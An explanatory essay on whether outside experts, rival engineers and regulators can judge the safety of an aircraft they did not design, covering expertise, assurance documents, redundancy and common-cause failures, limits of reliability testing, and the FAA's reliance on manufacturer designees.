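# Can outside experts judge the safety of a system they did not design?

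## What does it mean to judge a system from outside?

An *outsider* here is anyone who took no part in designing a system, however well qualified, and an outside safety judgement is an outsider's opinion about whether that system is safe. Regulators, insurers, accident investigators and expert witnesses give such opinions as part of their jobs, and university professors give them to journalists. The system may be a bridge, a chemical plant or a medical device. Aircraft are a convenient example because they are complicated, their failures kill people, and almost nobody who depends on them helped design them.

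### Three readers of one specification

Suppose a manufacturer gives the specification of a new airliner to a physics professor, an aeronautical engineer at a rival company, and an engineer who spent six years on the design, and asks each of them whether the aircraft is safe.

A *specification* is the written statement of what a system must do and within what limits, such as how much weight the aircraft must lift, how fast it may fly and how it must behave when an engine stops. The *design process* is the sequence of analyses, choices, tests and corrections the manufacturer went through to produce an aircraft meant to meet the specification. All three readers have the specification, but only the third has seen any of the design process.

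The professor can check the physics. If the stated range needs more energy than the fuel contains, he can show that the claim is impossible. But a physically possible aircraft can still be unsafe, and a physics degree doesn't cover much of what goes wrong with airliners, such as cracks that start at rivet holes, sensors that ice over, or a warning light that pilots misread. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue that scientists outside their own specialism have nothing special to offer to a public technical decision and belong with the rest of the public. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement outside their field.

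That is a little too strong for the fuel calculation. A later paper, *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016), describes how specialists sometimes bring in a person from another field to solve a set of equations or analyse some data, then take responsibility themselves for fitting the result into their work. The professor can help in this way, but an aeronautical engineer still has to work out what his result means for the aircraft.

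The rival's engineer knows what a specification of this kind ought to contain and notices when something is missing. She knows where similar aircraft have cracked, leaked and confused their crews. She does not know what happened in this project, such as which alternatives the team rejected, which test failed before the successful one, or what assumption about maintenance let the team save weight, and the specification may not tell her. Nancy Leveson notes in her textbook chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* that most complex systems come with voluminous documentation, much of it redundant or inconsistent, which sometimes omits the reasons for design choices.

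The third reader knows many of those reasons, but only for his part of the aircraft. Hundreds and often thousands of engineers build a modern system, as Leveson points out, and nobody can keep all the information needed for safe decisions in their head. If he designed the landing gear, he knows the flight-control software mainly from what colleagues told him. After six years of work, he also has a stake in the answer.

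### Competence and access

The readers differ in competence and access, which are easy to confuse. *Competence* is knowledge and skill in the system's technical field. *Access* is what a reader is allowed to consult about the particular system: its documents, test data and design history, and the people who built it. Both come in degrees. The four extreme combinations are shown below.

| | Wide access | Specification only |
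|---|---|---|
| Competent in the field | An independent aeronautical engineer who can read the test data and question the design team | The rival company's engineer |
| Not competent in the field | A lawyer in a crash case who holds every document the manufacturer produced | The physics professor |

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) made nearly the same distinction in *Epistemic Dependence*. A layman may lack the evidence for a belief because he has not carried out the inquiry. Or he may lack the training to carry it out, to weigh the evidence others have collected, or even to understand that evidence. Hardwig used himself as an example. He could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but could not assess their merits, and he could not read the literature on relativity at all because he had never mastered freshman calculus.

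Access may be of little use without competence. The lawyer with a room full of fatigue tests is not much better off than a layman who gets the use of an observatory, an example Hardwig quotes from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch. The layman would not know how to work the instruments and might wreck them before making a single observation. If he did get a result that contradicted astronomy, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his.

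Being able to ask the designers does not solve this either. In *Experts*, Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a domain than most people and is better at reasoning from it, with enough of both to be competent by an absolute standard. To show why the reasoning skill matters, he imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. The friend immediately answers whatever Max asks, so Max can give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is still not a mathematician. A reviewer who puts questions to the design team and writes down the replies is in the same position. Grundmann's definition concerns a whole domain, though, and a safety review concerns one object. The rival's engineer meets the definition for aircraft in general but has hardly any evidence about this aircraft.

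The objection "you did not design it" can mean two things. When it is raised against the professor, it mostly means that he does not know the field, which takes years to learn and which some people lack the talent for. Against the rival's engineer, it means that she has not seen the file. Someone, usually the manufacturer, could fix that within weeks by showing it to her. A manufacturer may have decent reasons for keeping the file closed, such as protecting trade secrets, but it is awkward for a company to dismiss a competent critic for not having seen test data that it chose to withhold.

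Safety engineers do not disqualify assessors for being outside the design team. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from hazardous equipment. The extract in *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?*, from the equipment maker Omron, requires assessors to be competent and adequately independent, and to consider the activities and outputs of every phase of the system's life. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, from the British engineering institution IET, also requires demonstrable competence to judge safety. These rules call for competence, access and independence, and the third reader is the least independent.

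### Doing the work and talking about it

Reading a system's documentation does not give an outside reviewer everything its engineers know. Engineers also have *tacit knowledge*, which comes from working on something and has never been fully written down. They may know, for example, that a certain seal goes stiff in the cold, or that a simulation overstates an aircraft's performance near a stall. A reviewer can learn some of this by talking to them, but how much is disputed. Two terms from Collins and Evans help describe the dispute.

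Collins and Evans began with their own field, sociology. A sociologist who studies a group of physicists starts with no expertise in the physics. After enough conversation he may acquire *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Very occasionally he goes further and acquires *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. The rival's engineer has contributory expertise in aeronautics. A reporter who has spent thirty years among accident investigators may have the interactional kind. A scientist who has neither kind in a field can still bring what Collins and Evans call *referred expertise*, which comes from having done the work in a related field. Collins and colleagues later added that a person needs at least interactional expertise in a new field to apply technical knowledge from another. An engineer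 who has only designed gearboxes must therefore learn to talk about flight-control software with the people who write it before his experience is of much use there.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that someone who has learned a field through talk alone can judge as well as a practitioner, at least when the task is to make a technical judgement and not to build anything. In their view, a field's spoken language is full of tacit knowledge, so a person immersed in it learns far more than words and grammar. They conjecture that, in principle, no test conducted purely in language could distinguish the best of these "interactional experts" from a practitioner. They looked for the point where this fails by testing blind people's command of the language of the sighted, and were surprised not to find it. They call the idea a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and admit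 that it is hard to test because the experimenter must show that those who pass learned from talk alone.

One of their examples comes close to a safety review. In 2000 Collins, who is not a physicist, argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Collins maintained, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, that the project needed more fundamental research on noise before it could build its hundred-million-dollar machines with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required displacement sensitivity, and that doing the same over a longer baseline was an engineering task. Collins could follow the reply and press his point, but he had taken that point from a physicist. Collins and colleagues conclude that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should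 not hold the power that goes with the professionals' responsibility. The same limit seems right for safety reviews, where an interactional expert can usefully question a design team but someone with contributory expertise should sign the verdict.

### Why specialists also depend on others

A system's designers, like outsiders, rely partly on trust. Hardwig argued that even experts often have no evidence for a claim, only good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He thought this reliance was rational and unavoidable, although philosophers had tended to regard it as second best. Anyone who insisted on checking everything himself, he argued, would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

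Hardwig's evidence was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles. The team put about 50 person-years into equipment and improvements to the accelerator. Collecting the data then took some 50 physicists perhaps another 50 person-years, and five regional groups searched more than two million pictures to isolate 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. As experimentalists, none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Hardwig concludes that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the role of a layman within his own field. The landing-gear engineer does this whenever he relies on the software team, and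 an aviation regulator does it when it lets designees, most of them manufacturers' employees, make some of its findings.

Hardwig concludes that a layman may raise an objection, even a fatal one, but must leave it to the experts to judge whether it is any good. The layman may refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig says such suspicions matter less between peers, because peers can test one another's arguments directly. He did not pursue the consequence that peers can test a claim only if they can see what supports it. If the rival's engineer is denied the test data, she is back in the layman's position on every point that depends on those data, and has to judge whether the manufacturer is honest. Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, the layman may have no rational method of choosing between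 them, a gap that Alvin Goldman later tried to fill.

### Four questions inside "is it safe?"

The three readers may also disagree because they are answering different questions. "Is it safe?" can hide at least four.

If an aircraft's specification requires it to stop within a certain distance on a wet runway, a test crew can measure whether it does. Engineers call this kind of check validation. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body called The 61508 Association, says the purpose of validation is to show that a finished product meets the specified requirements. A competent outsider with the test records can do this check about as well as an insider.

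A system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. If nobody wrote slush, or a wet runway with one brake out, into an aircraft's specification, the aircraft could pass every test and still run off the end of the runway. The 61508 Association expects a full safety assessment to go beyond validation and examine whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. The people who can judge this may not be the obvious ones. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in the north of England, government scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive half-lives and how the isotopes interact with soil and vegetation. Local farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, which bore directly on how to limit the damage, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and colleagues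 suggest that framing the problem as something like the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures would have brought in the farmers, who had contributory expertise despite having no scientific qualifications. Pilots and mechanics may have the same kind of expertise to bring to an aircraft's specification.

Even an aircraft that meets a good set of requirements has some chance of crashing, so judging its safety also means estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Guidance from The 61508 Association distinguishes two sources of dangerous failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts break, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of similar parts. Systematic failures come from errors in design, construction or operation. To judge those, an assessor has to examine how well the team prevented and caught its own mistakes. The specification is of little help with this, so the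 assessor needs access to the design process.

The usual standard for acceptable risk in British safety practice, which the Association also uses, is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". No measurement settles what is reasonable, because the answer depends on how much money or convenience people are willing to give up to avoid a death, and on who gives it up and who is exposed to the risk by flying. Collins and colleagues therefore separate a technical phase of decision-making, which produces knowledge about the world, from a political phase, which deals with preferences and priorities. They cite the dispute over the Brent Spar, an offshore oil installation. All sides eventually agreed that sinking it at sea would have done less ecological harm than dismantling it on land, but a person who wants the sea kept pure can accept that finding and still oppose the sinking. Collins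 and colleagues regard keeping the sea pure as a legitimate political aim, provided nobody presents it as a technical one.

Specialists take part in the political phase as citizens. A passenger or the physics professor, who had little to offer on rivet holes, has as much right as either engineer to say how many crashes in a decade are too many. They all still need an honest estimate of how many crashes to expect. Collins and colleagues think decision-makers may overrule the experts but may not misrepresent what the experts told them.

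## What can an engineer learn from an aircraft's specification and tests?

Suppose the manufacturer now sends the rival company's engineer every finished document behind the new airliner's safety claim, including the hazard analysis, the design drawings, the test reports and the argument that connects them. She still cannot question the design team or see its drafts, its minutes or the designs it abandoned. She can check much more than she could with the specification alone, but many entries in these documents are judgements, often recorded without the reasoning behind them.

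### The documents behind a safety claim

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers traditionally develop and justify a critical system such as an aircraft's flight control. The steps are easier to follow with a small example, such as the autopilot mode that keeps an aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude.

The engineers begin by describing the environment in which the autopilot will work: the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the crew and the sensors, including how and how often each sensor fails. If a condition is missing from the description, a reader cannot tell whether the engineers studied it and found it harmless or never thought of it.

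The system requirements specify what the autopilot must do but not how. If it must stay within 100 feet of the chosen altitude, an engineer can look up whether it did so in tests. She may not learn why the limit is 100 feet. It could be based on the spacing of air traffic or on what the previous model's hardware could achieve, and the difference matters if the new aircraft will fly in more crowded airspace.

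In the hazard analysis, the team looks for ways the autopilot could do harm, such as pitching the nose down without a command. The reader sees the final list, but not the hazards the team removed or the arguments about how serious the remaining ones are. Those arguments matter because, as the sociologist Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option*, the regulations do not class some parts as safety-critical, so a manufacturer does not have to demonstrate their reliability to the usual standard.

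The team then writes safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. In civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that engineers expect none in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. According to Downer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires that a safety-critical element fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 180 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic failure would have about a one in six chance of ever happening in that fleet. The reader can see this target in the specification, but whether the team applied it to the right failures depends on the hazard analysis.

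Next the team checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, a step called requirements validation. This can take several rounds, because a fix can create new hazards. To deal with a fire among the electronics, the engineers might add a fire-suppression system, and then they have to consider what happens when that system fails. They should stop when a round turns up nothing new. The finished document contains the last round, with each hazard matched to a requirement, so a reader cannot easily tell how hard the team looked before it stopped.

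The design describes how the autopilot will work. While writing it, the designers may notice further hazards and report them to the systems engineers, who decide whether to add them to the list. A reader of the design can see what the team chose to build, but not which of these hazards the systems engineers dismissed.

The team then verifies that the design and the finished product meet the safety requirements. The 61508 Association calls much the same check validation, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby use that word for checking whether the requirements are right. Much of the evidence comes from tests, but Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, notes that manufacturers may also show compliance by analysis, inspection, the architecture of the system or past findings of compliance. So a line marked "complies" may mean that somebody flew the manoeuvre, or that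 somebody argued the part was close enough to one the regulator had already accepted, in which case the reader needs to know how similar the two parts are.

Finally the team assembles an assurance case, an argument from all this evidence that the aircraft is safe enough for service. It is probably the most useful document for an outsider, because the team has to give its reasons, and Bloomfield and Rushby see the case partly as a way for other people to challenge those reasons. But the team is still arguing for a conclusion, and it may leave out objections that colleagues raised and it rejected.

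Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident through a failure of verification. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, and often further back to the hazard analysis and the description of the environment. Their example is the 737 MAX crashes, in which the makers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Their claim is about the engineering of systems such as flight control, and doesn't cover accidents caused by bad manufacture or maintenance. It suggests a limit to what an engineer can learn from finished documents, because the checks she can most easily repeat are those on whether the product meets its requirements, and these have gone well. To find hazards, she has to rely on what she knows from other aircraft, though that may be enough to spot one that the team missed.

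### Two channels and a common cause

To achieve one failure in a billion hours, engineers usually install two or three of a part and count on one surviving, rather than perfecting a single one. According to Downer, the mathematician John von Neumann discovered in 1956 that a system with such spares could be more reliable than any part in it. He had been trying to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers soon saw that they could also use the idea to calculate reliabilities far higher than any they could measure in a laboratory.

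A flight-control computer might have two channels, either of which can do the whole job. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The manufacturer can confirm that rate by running 100 channels for a year, which should produce about nine failures. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That is a tenth of the target rate, and it is the figure in the specification.

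Now suppose that one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels at once, such as water flooding the bay that houses them. These *common-cause failures* happen at 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and independent double failures barely add to that. The computer now fails a thousand times as often as specified and a hundred times as often as the target allows, although neither channel has become less reliable. To be sure of meeting the target, the manufacturer would have to know that fewer than about one in 11,000 channel failures also disables the other channel. It can't learn this on a test bench, because seeing 11,000 failures at 10⁻⁵ per hour would take more than a billion hours of running.

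NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used almost the same numbers in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They imagined several versions of a program, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in an hour, that fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testers could run the versions for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. They would be tempted to conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then estimate a failure rate for the system that is more than 300 times too low.

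The multiplication is also valid only if both channels are working at the start of the hour. An idle backup can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the main channel fails averages 0.5%. That raises the rate of double failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 500 times the stated figure. The FAA made a similar complaint about the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995, because a backup part that rarely moved could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one more failure away from disaster.

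In practice, it has been hard to predict what will disable several redundant parts at once. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after the aircraft flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, even though they had separate pumps and reservoirs. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics worked on all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. Downer, who recounts these cases, notes that redundancy calculations usually overlook such links between parts.

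Spare parts can even add to the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft is lost on about 2.8% of flights if it has two engines and about 3.9% if it has four. With four engines, it almost never loses them all without an explosion, but it has twice as many that might explode. Boeing has argued for the same reason, with very different probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines.

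The rival's engineer can learn something from the drawings about whether the channels would fail independently. She can see whether they have separate housings and power supplies, whether they are electrically isolated and how well they are shielded. Butler and Finelli think that with such precautions it is reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent, though this can't be proved. Regulators can still disagree about what such precautions require. The FAA and its European counterpart had identically worded rules on segregating redundant wiring but interpreted them differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring of the 747-400 late in certification.

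Physical separation doesn't protect against a mistake that both channels share. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because each had produced a number too large for it to handle. Engineers therefore sometimes have separate teams write different programs for the same task, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

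One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for every team. If one team's program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other team's program is more likely to fail on it too. Separate versions do improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. To judge how much they help in a particular aircraft, the rival's engineer would want to know whether the teams trained together, shared a specification or asked the same colleague for help.

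### What a passed bird-strike test establishes

Passing a test depends on many disputed choices, even though a test report can seem more reliable than a calculation because it records something that happened. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) shows this using the bird test for engines, one of the more straightforward tests in certification. Engine makers have to show that an engine can cope with birds, so testers run it up to high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon.

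Engines are too expensive to destroy in unlimited numbers, so the FAA tries to make each test reproduce the worst possible bird strike. Testers have to decide how many birds to fire, how heavy and fast they should be, and where they should hit. The birds are supposed to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines the greatest concern is stress on the front edge of a fan blade, but in some designs it may be stress at the root of the blade, or a twist that makes one blade strike the next. A heavier or faster bird can also move the weak point, so the testers have to make these choices together.

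The standard test uses a bird speed of 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing, when most strikes happen. Critics want 250 knots, the maximum allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade is likely to take the largest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association questioned whether anyone had proved this, and added that aircraft were increasingly exceeding 250 knots at low altitude. The right speed depends on how the blades in a given engine fracture, and specialists disagree about that too.

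Downer's conclusion that such questions have no objective or definitive answers seems too strong if it means that the test settles nothing. An engine that breaks up at 200 knots is unfit for service whatever happens at 250. The published rules give the speed, so outsiders can object to it, as the pilots did. But to find out whether 200 knots is the harder test for this engine, they would need the maker's blade data or engines to destroy. A pass also covers only the kind of bird fired at the engine. A 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand birds under four pounds, and a flock of swans could strain every engine on the aircraft.

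### Why more testing does not fill the gap

An engineer could test the complete system instead of relying on calculations that depend on assumptions, but showing that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take too long. A system that fails at a constant rate of r per hour has a chance of e^(−rt) of running for t hours without a failure. To be 99% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly 10⁻⁹ would have only a 1% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rt) to 0.01 gives t = ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion hours, which is about 525,000 years for one copy of the system.

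Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, and with 10,000 copies running at once it would still be 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Testers can plot how fast a program improves as they fix its faults and project the curve forward, but this does not avoid the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one repair to below 0.1% after six. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and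 Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence that it has not is another long run without failures.

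They also asked how much confidence a failure-free test should give. Someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, this person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure. If she needs an even chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, she essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins. At these levels, most of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

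Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. In principle, a million simulated copies of a flight computer, running at normal speed, could complete 4.6 billion hours in little more than six months. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that simulation had made very extensive testing feasible. But they pointed out that the doubt is then about whether the simulation, and the software that marks the answers right or wrong, can be trusted. For example, a simulator that never generates volcanic ash can't reveal failures caused by ash, however long it runs.

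These arguments are strongest for software and design mistakes. Engineers can often load a mechanical part well beyond anything it will meet in service and infer that it will survive normal use. Littlewood and Strigini note that this works because the stress on such a part is identifiable and the part's behaviour changes more or less smoothly. Software usually lacks both properties, and one combination of ordinary inputs may crash it.

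### Why airliners are reliable all the same

Airliners seem to refute all this, because they very rarely crash through technical failure. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from the accident record that their critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he accepts that tests and models cannot establish such reliability and that airliners have achieved it, then asks how they did so.

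He answers that the industry learned from its failures, slowly and at great expense. Engineers calculated and measured what they could, and when some aircraft failed in service, investigators found out what the tests and models had missed. This worked only because manufacturers changed their designs little from one aircraft to the next, so lessons from old models still held for new ones. They often delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised a real advantage over competitors. They also had to pay for research into near misses and accept findings that they were at fault.

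On Aloha Airlines flight 243 in 1988, an 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's cabin tore away at 24,000 feet. Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the designers had planned for tears. They had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect a crack, so that a tear would open a small flap and let the air out harmlessly. The design allowed for a 40-inch crack across two panels, about the damage the designers thought a broken engine blade might do. But salt water had crept between layers of the skin, and many small fatigue cracks had weakened it at once. An outsider who read the design documents would have found a sensible safeguard based on a sensible estimate of the worst damage. Questioning the designers might not have helped her much, because they had no better reason to doubt the safeguard than she did.

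Downer calls an accident that comes from a well-founded but wrong belief an "epistemic accident", and in later work a "rational accident". He excludes failures that ordinary checks should have caught, such as the missing bolts that apparently let a door plug blow out of an Alaska Airlines 737. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have had less experience to correct their beliefs.

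The same test results should therefore count for less when the design is new. Suppose two airliners pass identical tests, but one has its predecessor's wing and the other has a wing with a new structure and material. Their certificates may look alike, but only the first wing has decades of flying to support it. The rival's engineer can see from the drawings which parts are new. It is harder to judge how much the changes matter, and Downer argues that no regulator could perfectly define a "light modification". He also doubts that other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, can easily copy what aviation did.

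The evidence for Downer's explanation comes mostly from aviation, where engines, training and analysis also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to stable design. Whatever the answer, experience with an old design is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are alike.

### What process and experience can add

Engineers who certify critical systems answer the statistical argument by pointing to reasons for trusting an airliner besides its test hours. Competent people built it by methods that have worked before, and it resembles aircraft with long records. Bloomfield and Rushby's finding about verification supports this reply. Its methods are fairly elementary (mainly reviewing code, analysing it with software tools and testing), yet they know of no modern accident that resulted from a failure in verification.

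Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence in principle, since their mathematics allows an observer to begin with a strong belief in the system if she has good grounds. They object that the grounds are usually weaker than engineers suppose. If a company has used the same method on ten earlier projects, and all ten were as reliable as required, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance of success on the eleventh project at 11/12, or about 92%. Even with that impressive record, there is a one-in-twelve chance that the aircraft misses its reliability target, which is far from the assurance that people want.

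Even that figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar an automatic landing system is to one that carries the pilot's commands to the wings by computer. In 1993 nobody had a convincing measure of such similarity. The two returned to the question in 2011 and complained that industries had relied on recommended practices for years without collecting much evidence of how well those practices worked. They found it astonishing that users of the IEC 61508 standard still disagreed about what following it showed about the finished product.

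People have drawn opposite conclusions from Littlewood and Strigini's argument that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ for software. Some practitioners accept it and say regulators are therefore right to certify software on the strength of good practice, as the aviation standard DO-178B allowed. Others accept it too, but think the existing practices are inadequate and want better ones, without numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities.

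Littlewood and Strigini also suggest a better way to describe what good practice achieves. Careful reviews and proofs are meant to remove all faults, so they are evidence about the chance that a program has none, which Littlewood and Strigini call its probability of perfection. If an assessor is justified in being 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, then the chance that a fault in it ever causes an accident is at most 1%, however long the aircraft flies. Reaching that figure doesn't take billions of hours of testing, but it doesn't show that the program meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and 1% over the life of a fleet may be more than the public would knowingly accept. In their 1993 paper, they proposed that people could forgo the system where the evidence falls short, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least for its first years in service. They regarded the second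 choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

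## How does a regulator judge an aircraft it did not design?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask a manufacturer for documents that a rival's engineer will never see, and it can question the people who wrote them. Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, the FAA must also find that the design meets its regulations, a process called type certification. Yet in 1990 one of its senior certification managers told a safety conference that the agency could not guarantee safe flying, and that manufacturers and airlines had the main responsibility for it.

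Downer quotes this remark in *Watching the Watchmaker* and largely agrees with it. He argues that the FAA can't know a modern airliner well enough to judge it directly, so it judges the engineers who do know it. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 and grounded in 2019 after two crashes, is a hard test of that approach.

### Why the FAA relies on the manufacturer's engineers

An airliner has too many systems for the FAA's staff to examine, but Downer thinks more staff would not solve the problem. The regulations can't spell out what makes every design adequate, so somebody has to judge whether a given design complies, as with the bird test. Judging well takes tacit knowledge of the system, which the FAA's staff often lack. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system.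 Its staff did not know this advanced computer system well enough to help set the tests or check compliance.

The people who do such work for the FAA are its *designees*. Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s. Engineering designees usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, hold key technical jobs at the manufacturer and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays and usually nominates them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them.

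The FAA is supposed to leave routine matters to designees and keep the important ones, such as writing the standards, designing the tests and making the final finding, but it has delegated more and more of its own share. Downer reports that between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while the number of FAA certification staff rose by 31%. The ratio of designees to FAA employees rose from about 3 to 1 in March 1980 to 11 to 1 in 1992, and was more than 30 to 1 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95% of its regulatory activities.

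The FAA delegated most in the branches responsible for advanced computer systems and least in those for less innovative fields such as aircraft structures. This is awkward because experience with older aircraft is least useful for judging the newest systems, which are also the ones the regulator understands least. The FAA tried to build its own expertise. It identified 23 subjects that each needed a national specialist, but at the time of Downer's figures, it had authorised only 11 posts and filled 8.

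Other regulators also let companies check themselves. A health inspector can't watch every burger restaurant, but he can inspect a few kitchens to find out how honestly the owners check their own. Downer suggests that the FAA can't do this as easily, because for some systems it lacks the knowledge to carry out even one inspection unaided.

### Judging people in place of aircraft

Unlike the FAA, the designees know the aircraft, but they lack the agency's independence from its manufacturer. Downer says the agency therefore checks whether the designees are competent and honest, then relies on what they say about the aircraft. He calls this *second-order regulation*. A National Research Council committee recommended something close to it in 1998, when it advised the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations and spend less effort looking for problems in particular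 designs.

A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence told interviewers that a single organisation could contain some groups he would trust with safety-critical work and others he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". Another, in the oil industry, said that regulators often asked contractors to consult them before replacing certain key people.

To form such opinions, a regulator needs to know whose views count among engineers. Sociologists call the specialists who actively help settle a technical question its *core set*. An outsider may be able to learn what the core set thinks without being able to repeat its work. For example, anyone familiar with epidemiology in the 1970s would have known that specialists agreed smoking caused lung cancer, although courts and other public institutions took much longer to accept it.

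Downer thinks the FAA's engineers have this kind of interactional expertise, because they talk to the aircraft's designers throughout the project. They hear who is careful, who cuts corners and which systems make colleagues uneasy. If influential engineers have serious doubts about a design, the FAA is likely to find out. This gives the FAA's engineers an advantage over the rival's engineer, since the finished documents rarely record such things. But they learn of a problem this way only if someone on the project has noticed it and feels free to tell them.

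A 2004 audit of 90 FAA certification engineers' training records found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in subjects such as human relations and leadership. Downer reads this as a sign that the agency's real work is assessing people, but it could equally mean that the agency was losing the ability to tell when those people were wrong.

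Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, who also study the role of science in public decisions, objected to relying on the core set because someone first has to decide who belongs to it, and that decision can exclude people with relevant knowledge. Downer applies their objection to campaigners who want to make aircraft crashes easier to survive. In about 80% of American airline accidents, a human body can withstand the impact. By some estimates, fire, smoke or toxic fumes cause about three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents. The campaigners have asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers and rear-facing seats. They have had little success, partly because airlines dislike the cost and the effect on customers, and partly because aviation specialists measure safety by how rarely aircraft crash.

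A consensus among engineers who work on preventing crashes does not establish whether smoke hoods are worth their cost, and a regulator who listens only to those engineers may never consider the question.

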